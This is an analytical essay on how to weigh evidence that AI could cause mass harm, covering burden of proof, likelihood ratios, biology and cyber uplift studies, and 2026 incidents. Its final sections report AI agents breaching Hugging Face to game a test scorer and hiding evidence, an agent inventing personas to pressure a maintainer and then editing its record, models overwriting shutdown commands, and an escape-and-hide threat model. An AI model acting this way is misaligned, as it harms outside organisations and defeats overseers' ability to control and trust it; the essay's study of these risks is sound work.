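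The same analysis applies to warnings about AI. Truong and colleagues compare Andreessen's argument with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators or get around security measures. He says developers train their systems on computers connected to the internet, so a system that could find the security flaws around it could escape by itself and would hide its escape. It could then improve itself unobserved on less controlled computers until it was smart enough to kill everyone.

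Researchers can use today's models to test much of the argument that AI could kill everyone. They can put a model in a sealed environment with a known flaw and see whether it gets out, give it a reason to mislead its operators and see whether it does, or measure how much AI research it can do without help. But they can't use present systems to test the last step, that an AI could become smart enough to kill everyone. Success at every earlier step would make that claim more credible without showing that it is true.

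Truong and colleagues trace the disagreement to whether such arguments have testable content and whether the escape story is coherent. Yudkowsky seems to be right that the beginning of his story can be tested, and Andreessen seems to be right that the end can't. But the tests only help if the people giving the warning say beforehand how much a failure at an early step would lower their estimate. This is hard for Soares to do because he considers the details of the route unimportant.

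Andreessen's question about the danger zone has a better answer now than in 2023. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. Many such frameworks name a level of capability and what the company will do if a model reaches it. A test can then show whether a model has reached that level, although the company may well have set it too high or too low.

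### Who has to prove what?

Andreessen puts the burden of proof on those who warn of a harm, while *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) puts it on those who dismiss the warning. It argues that when the possible harm is enormous, the case for setting the concern aside has to meet an exceedingly high standard, and that dismissive experts should ask whether they have realistically estimated their chance of being wrong. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) puts the burden on developers, who would have to establish that their technology is safe at release and for as long as it runs.

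A burden of proof determines who wins when the evidence is inconclusive. Criminal courts acquit people whom the jurors think are probably guilty, because convicting an innocent person is the worse error. Civil courts, where less is usually at stake, decide on the balance of probabilities, so the same evidence could lead to a different verdict. People who argue about the burden of proof are therefore mostly arguing about which mistake would be worse, and settling that won't show how dangerous AI is.

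Putting the burden of proof on developers can be practical, at least where engineers can break a hazard into parts they can test. Since 1968 the US Defense Department has required that a warhead caught in an accident, such as a fire or a plane crash, have less than one chance in a million of producing a nuclear explosion. Designers can't stage enough accidents to check this directly, so they test the switches and other components and calculate the overall risk. There is no comparable limit on the chance that a president orders a launch by mistake, because nobody knows how to break that risk into parts that a laboratory could test.

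Nobody can reliably work out from an AI model's components how it will behave in a new situation, so at present it is probably more like the president than the switch. *AI Risk Skepticism* concedes that complete proof is unlikely in some domains. Somebody would therefore have to choose a level of assurance short of certainty, as the Defense Department did.

### What counts as evidence

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on the safety of frontier models and said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. He also asked a group of scholars for advice. In their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) defined evidence broadly. Besides observed harm, they count comparisons with historical cases, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.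 As an example, they write that "we do not need to observe a nuclear weapon explode" to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

The example is sound, as the history of 1940 to 1945 shows, but it only shows that theory *can* be enough, and the theory in that case was physics with measured constants. Even with good physics, scientists misjudged the Castle Bravo test. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe today's methods for evaluating AI as nascent and ad hoc. They give this immaturity as their reason for interpreting evidence broadly, though one could just as well conclude that immature methods deserve less weight. Both conclusions seem partly right. If weak methods are the only ones available, it makes sense to use them and treat the results as tentative.

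Observed harm can partly make up for a poorly understood mechanism, and vice versa. In the 1950s epidemiologists showed that smokers died of lung cancer far more often than other people, well before anyone could explain in detail how smoke causes tumours. In 1940 the case that an atomic bomb would be dangerous rested on a known mechanism, because no such bomb had yet killed anyone. The argument that AI will cause extinction has neither observed deaths nor a complete mechanism to support it, so it needs more from the other kinds of evidence than the claims about smoking and the bomb did.

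Following the first edition of the international report, Bommasani and colleagues treat scams, bias and non-consensual sexual imagery as harms with clear evidence. They call the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control unclear but growing. Experts looking at it in 2025 disagreed, with some expecting society-wide harm within months and others thinking it decades away. Bommasani and colleagues recommend concentrating on *marginal risk*, which extends the idea of uplift to all kinds of harm.

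### Waiting too long and acting too soon

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demands for more evidence have a history of being used to delay needed action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, who argued against action on climate change, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The paper prints these lines next to a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing the California bill and invites readers to guess which is which. It also quotes S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign of delay and later broke with the company. He called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

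They add that the available evidence isn't a fair sample. Companies choose what to disclose: after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft never published an account of what had gone wrong. And a disaster without precedent leaves a clean record until the day it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it broke up on its tenth launch in 1986. (Laplace's rule, applied to those nine flights, gives a 1 in 11 chance of disaster on the next, which is not much comfort to a crew.)

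On several shuttle flights before Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers had found damage to the same kind of rubber seal that failed on Challenger, which gave them reason to worry. Casper and colleagues write that the empirical evidence looked good until the loss, but that isn't quite right, because it looked good only to people who were counting disasters. The example supports the case for testing intermediate claims better than the case for acting without evidence.

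Tobacco is an imperfect parallel for a similar reason. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the doctor of 1965 was resisting evidence that already existed. Climate change is a closer parallel. In 1990 the physics of greenhouse gases was long established, but the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change thought unequivocal detection of the human effect was probably at least a decade away.

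Casper and colleagues also picked cases in which the warning was right, but other warnings have been wrong. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, argued against waiting for certainty about Iraq's nuclear programme, saying "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". The United States invaded six months later, and its own inspectors then concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. Fear of nuclear power may be another example. Truong and colleagues say that badly resolved public arguments about risk arguably led to too little investment in nuclear power and too much in fossil fuels.

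Bengio and colleagues call the problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

The dilemma is worse if clear signs of danger come late. Suppose a law takes two years to write and enforce. A government that waits for the first clear sign will act too late if it comes six months before the harm, but waiting adds little risk if it comes five years before. Nobody knows which case applies to AI. In the interviews that Truong and colleagues analysed, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expected progress to be gradual enough for guardrails to keep up, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy held that an existential risk allows no second chance.

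### A test that both sides can use

Andreessen and Casper would probably disagree about how much evidence is enough, but they needn't disagree about how much a given finding is worth. A finding supports a hypothesis to the degree that it is likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Statisticians call the ratio of those two probabilities the likelihood ratio, and they use it to update the odds:

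odds after the finding = odds before × (probability of the finding if the danger exists ÷ probability of the finding if it doesn't)

Suppose someone thinks a model is as likely as not to have a certain dangerous ability, so the odds are 1 to 1. A study would find no sign of the ability half the time if the model has it and 95% of the time if it doesn't. If the study finds no sign of it, the likelihood ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53, so the odds fall to 0.53 to 1. That is a probability of 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.95), or about 34%.

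The null result is evidence of safety, and dismissing it would be a mistake, but it is weaker than the headline "study finds no danger" would suggest. A positive result would have counted for much more, because this study seldom raises false alarms but often misses real dangers. It would have raised the odds of danger to 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%.

A second null result would lower the probability to about 22%, and a third to about 13%, but only if the studies miss things for unrelated reasons. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. If that was why the first study missed the ability, a second study of the same kind would probably miss it too and add very little evidence.

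The same arithmetic applies to someone who treats good behaviour as evidence of danger. If a deceptive, dangerous model behaves well in 99% of tests and a safe model behaves well in all of them, then good behaviour in a test has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 for danger over safety. It is therefore only very weak evidence against danger, as the suspicious person says, but it can't be evidence for danger.

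The 81 years without a nuclear attack count heavily against a yearly risk as high as 5%, but they are poor evidence that the risk is very low. The chance of going 81 years without an attack is 92% if the yearly risk is 0.1% and 44% if it is 1%, only about a twofold difference.

In these terms, an extraordinary claim is one with low starting odds, which gives Andreessen's third premise a definite meaning. Someone who gives a claim a 1% chance needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false to reach 50%. A positive result from the study above would move that person to about 9%, and someone who started at 50% to about 91%. The two could agree about the study and still disagree about AI because they started with different probabilities.

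Supplying the probabilities is a serious difficulty. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who think it meaningless to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. This is a strong objection to estimates of the probability of extinction, but a weaker one to estimates of a particular test's reliability, because researchers can train a model to have an ability and conceal it, then measure how often the test finds it.

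### Believing and acting

After the null result, the probability that the model has the dangerous ability is 34%, so a reasonable person would believe that it probably lacks it. Whether to act anyway depends on what the measure costs and how much damage it would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger would do 100 units of damage if it is real. A ban would cost 40 units and prevent all of the damage, while a rule requiring companies to report incidents would cost 1 unit and prevent a tenth of it.

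At 50%, the ban saves 50 units on average and uses 40, a net gain of 10, while the reporting rule saves 5 and uses 1, a net gain of 4, so the ban is better. At 34%, the ban saves only 34 units, a net loss of 6, while the reporting rule saves 3.4, still a net gain of 2.4. The ban has a net benefit only above 40%, and the reporting rule has one above 10%. The same study can therefore be a good reason to drop one measure but not another.

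The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by 17 researchers, with Bommasani as first author, partly because it did not disclose that five of them had commercial affiliations. But the article asked for a high standard of evidence only where governments pursue "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate argument for postponing substantive rules. They think it is a reason to go ahead with process rules, because registering models, reporting incidents and letting outsiders assess risks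 all produce the missing evidence.

Bommasani and colleagues likewise want policies that generate evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI safety researchers agree on, calls for reporting by frontier developers for the same purpose. Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the cost of registration when they call it negligible. Andreessen warns that established firms can use regulation to protect themselves from competitors, and paperwork is a greater burden for a small company than for a large one. A threshold that exempts cheaper models would reduce that burden but not remove it.

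Policymakers also have to decide what should prompt the more expensive measures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that safety and security policy respond mainly to demonstrated capabilities, without waiting for widespread use. It adds that whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders also depends on practical barriers, which a demonstration may not reveal.

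The response to the Frisch–Peierls memorandum came in stages. In 1940 the British government set up a committee of physicists to check the numbers, which cost very little, rather than start building a bomb. The committee reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The United States later built the enormous factories needed to make one.

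## Does present evidence show that AI can help people kill on a mass scale?

A feasible bomb was still a long way from a usable one, and a pathogen design is likewise only the start of a biological attack. Bill Gates's claim that AI can already "empower a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions" therefore raises the question of whether an attacker could turn a design into a usable weapon. According to Osmonbekov, Gates thinks small groups using AI can now make a pathogen "worse than smallpox".

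The size of the harm is the more plausible part of the claim. By a common estimate, the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 50 million people out of a world population of about 1.8 billion. The same share of today's 8.3 billion would be about 230 million. A billion deaths would be 12% of humanity, a larger share than any pandemic of the past few centuries has killed. So the dispute is mostly about whether a small group could cause such a pandemic, and how much AI would help.

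### Where help would matter

Someone who wants to kill thousands of people with a pathogen has to know what to do, have the laboratory skill, get the materials, produce enough of the agent and release it so that it reaches people. Very few people have got far. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and the intent to kill, but its attempts at biological attack in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people, used nerve gas. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who already had the skill and the materials.

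These cases happened without AI, so a fair test of how much AI helps includes them in its baseline. A chatbot that explains something also found in a library book may save the reader a few hours, but it hasn't created a new danger.

The effect of AI help depends on which step it makes easier. In an invented example, an attacker has a 50% chance of working out what to do, then a 5% chance of managing the laboratory work, a 20% chance of getting the materials, a 20% chance of producing enough and a 50% chance of releasing it effectively. The chance of completing all five steps is 1 in 2,000. An AI model that guaranteed success at the first step would raise that to 1 in 1,000, while one that guaranteed success at the laboratory work would raise it to 1 in 100. Help with one step can multiply the overall chance by at most one divided by the chance of passing that step unaided, so it can matter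 most where people are now most likely to fail. AI could also encourage more people to try, and ten attempts with a 1 in 2,000 chance each are about as likely to lead to an attack as one attempt with a 1 in 200 chance.

Knowledge stopped being the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons long ago. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked a few new physics PhDs to design a bomb using only public sources, and within about three years they had a credible design. No terrorist group has built one since, largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to get. Eric Xing gives much the same explanation for the scarcity of chemical weapons. But Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that genetic sequences of dangerous agents are widely available and that some basic laboratory kits cost a few hundred dollars online. If materials are a weaker barrier in biology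 than in nuclear physics, knowledge and skill matter more in biology.

### What the models know

AI models already do very well on written tests of biology. SecureBio, a non-profit, wrote 322 questions about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong, and gave parts of the test to about three dozen leading experts. According to Hindustan Times, the experts averaged 22%, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. In a study by the research division of the AI firm Scale AI, novices with a model's help scored 28%, which was higher than the experts' average but less than half the top score for models working alone.

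Across eight sets of biology questions, the Scale AI team found that novices with a model were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices without one. But Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the newspaper that producing a live virus is much harder than just putting genetic material into cells. Much of the difficulty is in handling delicate materials and working out why an experiment failed, and a multiple-choice test can't measure those skills.

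### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. They recruited the participants around Boston, and most were undergraduates with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without the models. The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals were less of an obstacle than they would be for the public.

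Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless laboratory tool. Staff taught participants only about safety. The people who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had assumed certain completion rates when they planned the trial. They also collected forecasts from subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

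| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, whereas both sets of predictions were that AI would more than double the rate. But there were only nine completions in all, so chance could have greatly affected the result. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

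If AI had really doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. We can put that into a likelihood ratio. The trial would miss a real doubling 64% of the time, and would correctly find nothing about 95% of the time if there was no effect, so the ratio is about 0.67. Somebody who had thought a doubling as likely as no effect should drop from 50% to about 40%. For a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the same person should drop from 50% to about 22%. (The actual counts leaned slightly against AI, which lowers both figures a little further.)

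So the trial is decent evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence against a smaller effect, and there are signs of one. After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32. These analyses deserve less weight than the one registered in advance, because there are many ways to pool data and some will give more impressive results than others.

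However, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The models often gave wrong answers when the work required choosing the right genetic parts, and Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that these answers "looked plausible". Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

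The trial tested only knowledge and laboratory skill. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did each task separately. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks into one project, which would lower the chance of success. But an attacker could also take longer than the trial's eight weeks, recruit a biology graduate or learn to use the models better than these students did. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

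The trial also can't refute Gates's claim, because he places the biological threshold in early 2026 and the newest models in the trial came out in August 2025. It does show that good test scores can badly mislead people about laboratory results, and that five novices managed the core tasks without any AI.

### What trained biologists gain

Gates was talking about small groups that design something new, and such a group would probably include someone with training. Much of the evidence on whether AI helps trained people comes from AI companies' own tests. The companies publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Most of these tests grade written plans instead of laboratory work.

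In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on planning a biological threat, and the gains from using its model were small enough to be chance. By spring 2026 the gains were clearer. In trials described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates planned virology work and catastrophic scenarios. Those who used a model scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but graders didn't consider even the best plans fully viable. A plan that scores 73% higher may be no more dangerous if it still fails at one essential step. OpenAI and Anthropic also used different tests, so we can't calculate a rate of progress from the two results.

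Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says it can no longer give that assurance about current models, and that it released recent ones, notably Claude Fable 5, with stronger safeguards as a precaution. It gave the same reason for the stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The lack of assurance does not show that the current models are dangerous.

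All of these results come from a developer testing its own product. The company decides which tests to run, where to set the threshold and what to publish. It has a reason to understate danger, since a bad result can delay a release, and some reason to overstate it, since a dangerous model may seem more capable. An outside laboratory with full access to the model could check the results. But if it only graded written plans, it would still have to guess how well they would work in practice.

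### Five cases from real users

Anthropic also described five cases of biological research on its platform. One group sought help with a grant application for work that could make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily or evade immunity. Another researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox and mpox. The other two cases involved research on venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes.

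By its own account, Anthropic blocked only some of this work. The headline of The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) suggests a series of foiled plots, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, wrote of five "concerning chats" that the company had blocked. Anthropic's filters stopped the chikungunya application, but Claude later helped to edit papers from the same research. The bird flu researcher worked for weeks with older, weaker models, which Anthropic says gave mainly clerical help. The filters did not stop the smallpox-family application because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, and they did not stop the toxin work largely because they were not designed to. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator in the chikungunya case was back within days.

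Anthropic does not claim that any of these people meant harm, and says the cases are not evidence that an attack is imminent. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal *Science* that he thought many of the experiments, perhaps all, were basic biology, according to a Greek account of the journal's report, Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* (2026). He pointed out that virologists often study mutations that already occur in nature. He also said that Claude can refuse even to compare the genomes of two Ebola strains, so a count of blocked requests would be a poor measure of how many people intend harm.

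Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky research on pathogens, found Andersen's view complacent. He stressed that in all five cases the users had hidden their identities and got round Anthropic's controls, which he thought conscientious researchers wouldn't do. But Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, pointed out that Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, so researchers there have to disguise their connection to use it, whatever their research is for. Military funding is also weak evidence of harmful intent, because armed forces in many countries pay for work on infectious disease.

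Koblentz seems to be right that the disguises show little. If nearly every user in a blocked country hides, an honest virologist is about as likely to hide as a weapons scientist, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. One researcher's request to keep the identity of toxins vague in progress reports is somewhat more suspicious, but it also has innocent explanations, such as protecting unpublished work.

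Wain-Hobson quotes Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, as saying that he saw nothing in the five cases that researchers couldn't have done without AI, although AI puts such methods within reach of more people. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who has advised Anthropic, warned that people may be overestimating how much current models can help people misuse biology. Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for defence against biological weapons, told The New York Times that Russia, China and North Korea still develop such weapons and that the United States must deny their researchers access to these models.

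Weber's argument could hold even if AI helps each person only a little. A state programme already has skilled staff, equipment and materials, so a modest gain in speed could matter to it. Gates warned of a different danger, from a lone bioterrorist or small group. The five cases provide little evidence about that danger, because the users were working scientists and Anthropic describes no plan to release anything.

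Intent is clearer in cases involving conventional weapons. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code for rockets and missiles, including one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic's filters blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which seems to have failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. This is good evidence that people who want weapons find AI useful for building them. It doesn't show that the group could have killed thousands, and other armed groups have built missiles without AI.

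### Making and releasing a pathogen

Only an agent that spreads from person to person could plausibly kill hundreds of millions, which excludes venoms and toxins. Contagion also makes the later steps of an attack easier, because infected people pass the disease on themselves and the attacker doesn't have to make and spread enough for every victim, as with a toxin. This is a good reason to doubt that material will be as great an obstacle to biological terrorism as it has been to nuclear terrorism.

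But nobody can be sure how well a new virus will spread among people until it does. AI models trained on biological data might improve predictions. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that these specialised models could change the threat, although he thought current chatbots had not. Immune systems, hospitals, vaccines and people staying at home could still make a virus spread less or kill fewer people than predicted. No trial like the one by Hong and colleagues has tested these later steps, and nobody should run one, because it would put people's lives at risk.

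### From a break-in to deaths

The evidence that AI has the necessary skill is much stronger for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 it announced that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a well-guarded company would be harder to attack.

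Criminals and spies are already using AI to attack real networks. In one theft that Anthropic describes, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login credentials from more than 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours. A Russian espionage group used agents to rewrite its malware whenever security products detected it. The victims of these attacks lost data and privacy. Other intruders, at an energy company, claimed they could control the current in customers' home car chargers. If true, that would be a step closer to physical danger.

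To kill people, an intruder has to reach a system that lives depend on, make it fail in a harmful way and keep the staff from working around the failure. Hospitals are the best-documented example. In June 2024 criminals locked the computers of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, and an NHS trust later confirmed that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, compared American hospitals before and after such attacks, and estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Those attacks happened before capable AI agents existed, so the deaths are part of the baseline against which any uplift from AI would be measured.

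To kill thousands of people, a cyberattack would probably have to cause long failures at many hospitals at once or a disaster at an industrial site. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, shows that an industrial disaster can kill that many people. In 2017 hackers got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, but the plant shut itself down and nobody was hurt. In July 2024 a faulty security update crashed about 8.5 million computers, including many in hospitals, and no mass deaths followed. That is somewhat reassuring, but the failure was accidental and engineers quickly had a fix, which an attacker would try to prevent.

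AI clearly helps attackers break into computer networks, and it could help them hit many targets at once. Whether it makes mass deaths much more likely depends on the steps after the break-in. Many industrial plants have mechanical safeguards, such as pressure valves, that no computer controls, and a model that can take over an office network may not help an attacker defeat them.

### What would strengthen or weaken the claim

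Nobody has publicly shown that AI today enables a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions of people. Models have the knowledge to help, and they probably help novices a little in the laboratory. Gates's further claim that AI makes nuclear weapons "look like nothing" is even weaker as a description of present capability, because governments already have thousands of warheads.

The most direct test of the biological claim would be to repeat the novice trial with 2026 models and more people. A trial with roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as before, would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing from the internet group's 6.6% rate. If 30% of the AI group finished and the internet group stayed near 6%, Gates's claim would look much stronger. Nearly equal rates would be strong evidence against the idea that AI greatly helps novices, but not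 against the idea that it greatly helps experts.

A similar trial with trained biologists would be more relevant to the small groups Gates has in mind. It could use harmless organisms and compare how often the biologists solve unfamiliar problems with and without AI. Investigators could also test the supply chain by posing as customers and trying to buy restricted materials. A gain in skill would be more dangerous if these purchases were easy than if suppliers nearly always blocked them. For cyberattacks, the comparable test is whether models can get past active defenders and then interfere with realistic copies of hospital or industrial controls.

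Evidence from a real plot could be stronger than any of these if investigators could show that AI got the plotters past a particular step they had failed at before. Wain-Hobson reports that Google told the BBC about a person who had asked its Gemini model for complete instructions for making biological weapons. Such a request is evidence of interest, and perhaps of intent, but not of ability.

Another year without an AI-assisted epidemic would weaken the claim only slightly, because even the imaginary attacker described earlier, with an AI model that never failed in the laboratory, would fail 99 times out of 100.

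## Does present evidence show that AI systems could cause mass harm on their own?

Nate Soares describes the danger of loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. Unlike bioterrorism aided by AI, this danger doesn't require a person who wants to kill people. The claim that loss of control could cause mass harm combines three claims: that AI systems act against instructions; that they can do so outside a test, where the results affect real people; and that they could defeat attempts to stop them and cause deaths on a large scale.

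Each of these claims has less evidence behind it than the one before. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* points out that the earlier public warnings were all predictions, while the incidents of 2026 are documented.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems and that the company didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well agents can attack software through known flaws.

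The best outside account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices to produce it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of these later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

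Many of these agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use couldn't be used. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, whereas Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test. The agents could already produce answers, which METR believes would have passed without the attack. They held these back because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them.

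According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the agents gained administrator rights on some of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have rewritten its private code. The company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets. The commentator Philipp Dubach writes that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and that their access ended on 13 July.

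OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes earlier signs of trouble, including agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several of these signs, and that its agents had also got into the environments of other outside organisations.

METR's investigators acknowledge weaknesses in their account. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they marked any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied for much of the reading on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their count of the agents under investigation is probably about right, but those agents' motives are harder to establish from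 records like these.

### AISI's 122 runs

Two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident. It was testing whether agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

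In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considers this the clearest example it has seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

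Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are less reliable because the nine Mythos 5 runs weren't independent events. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that it had left behind. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

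### Did the agents disobey anyone?

AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, as it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. So the agents acted against AISI's intentions, but they didn't break an explicit rule against contacting outsiders.

The Hugging Face case is closer to disobedience. Before they act, models write out a chain of thought, a text of apparent reasoning. METR found agents that noted in their chain of thought that the attack was outside their assigned task, then joined it anyway. At least one agent stayed out and described the activity as malicious in its chain of thought.

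There is little doubt that AI systems sometimes act against what their operators want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models working through maths problems were told to shut down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, in some cases even after the researchers had explicitly told them not to. Cheating also seems to be common. According to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, AISI had recently reported that every frontier model it tested for cheating did cheat.

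The behaviour in July affected real organisations, but all of it began inside a test, under conditions that ordinary customers don't get. Whether it counts as happening outside a test therefore depends on what "outside" means. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere, but this is only mildly reassuring because companies can miss such activity. A former OpenAI safety worker writes in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard* that Anthropic and Meta also revealed hacking by their agents this summer, and had noticed it only after OpenAI's case became public.

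### Two readings of the incidents

Some people see the incidents as early instances of loss of control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one people get. The former OpenAI worker in DT Next stresses that the agents understood that their behaviour was unsanctioned and hid evidence of it, and that none of the 1,200 reported it to OpenAI.

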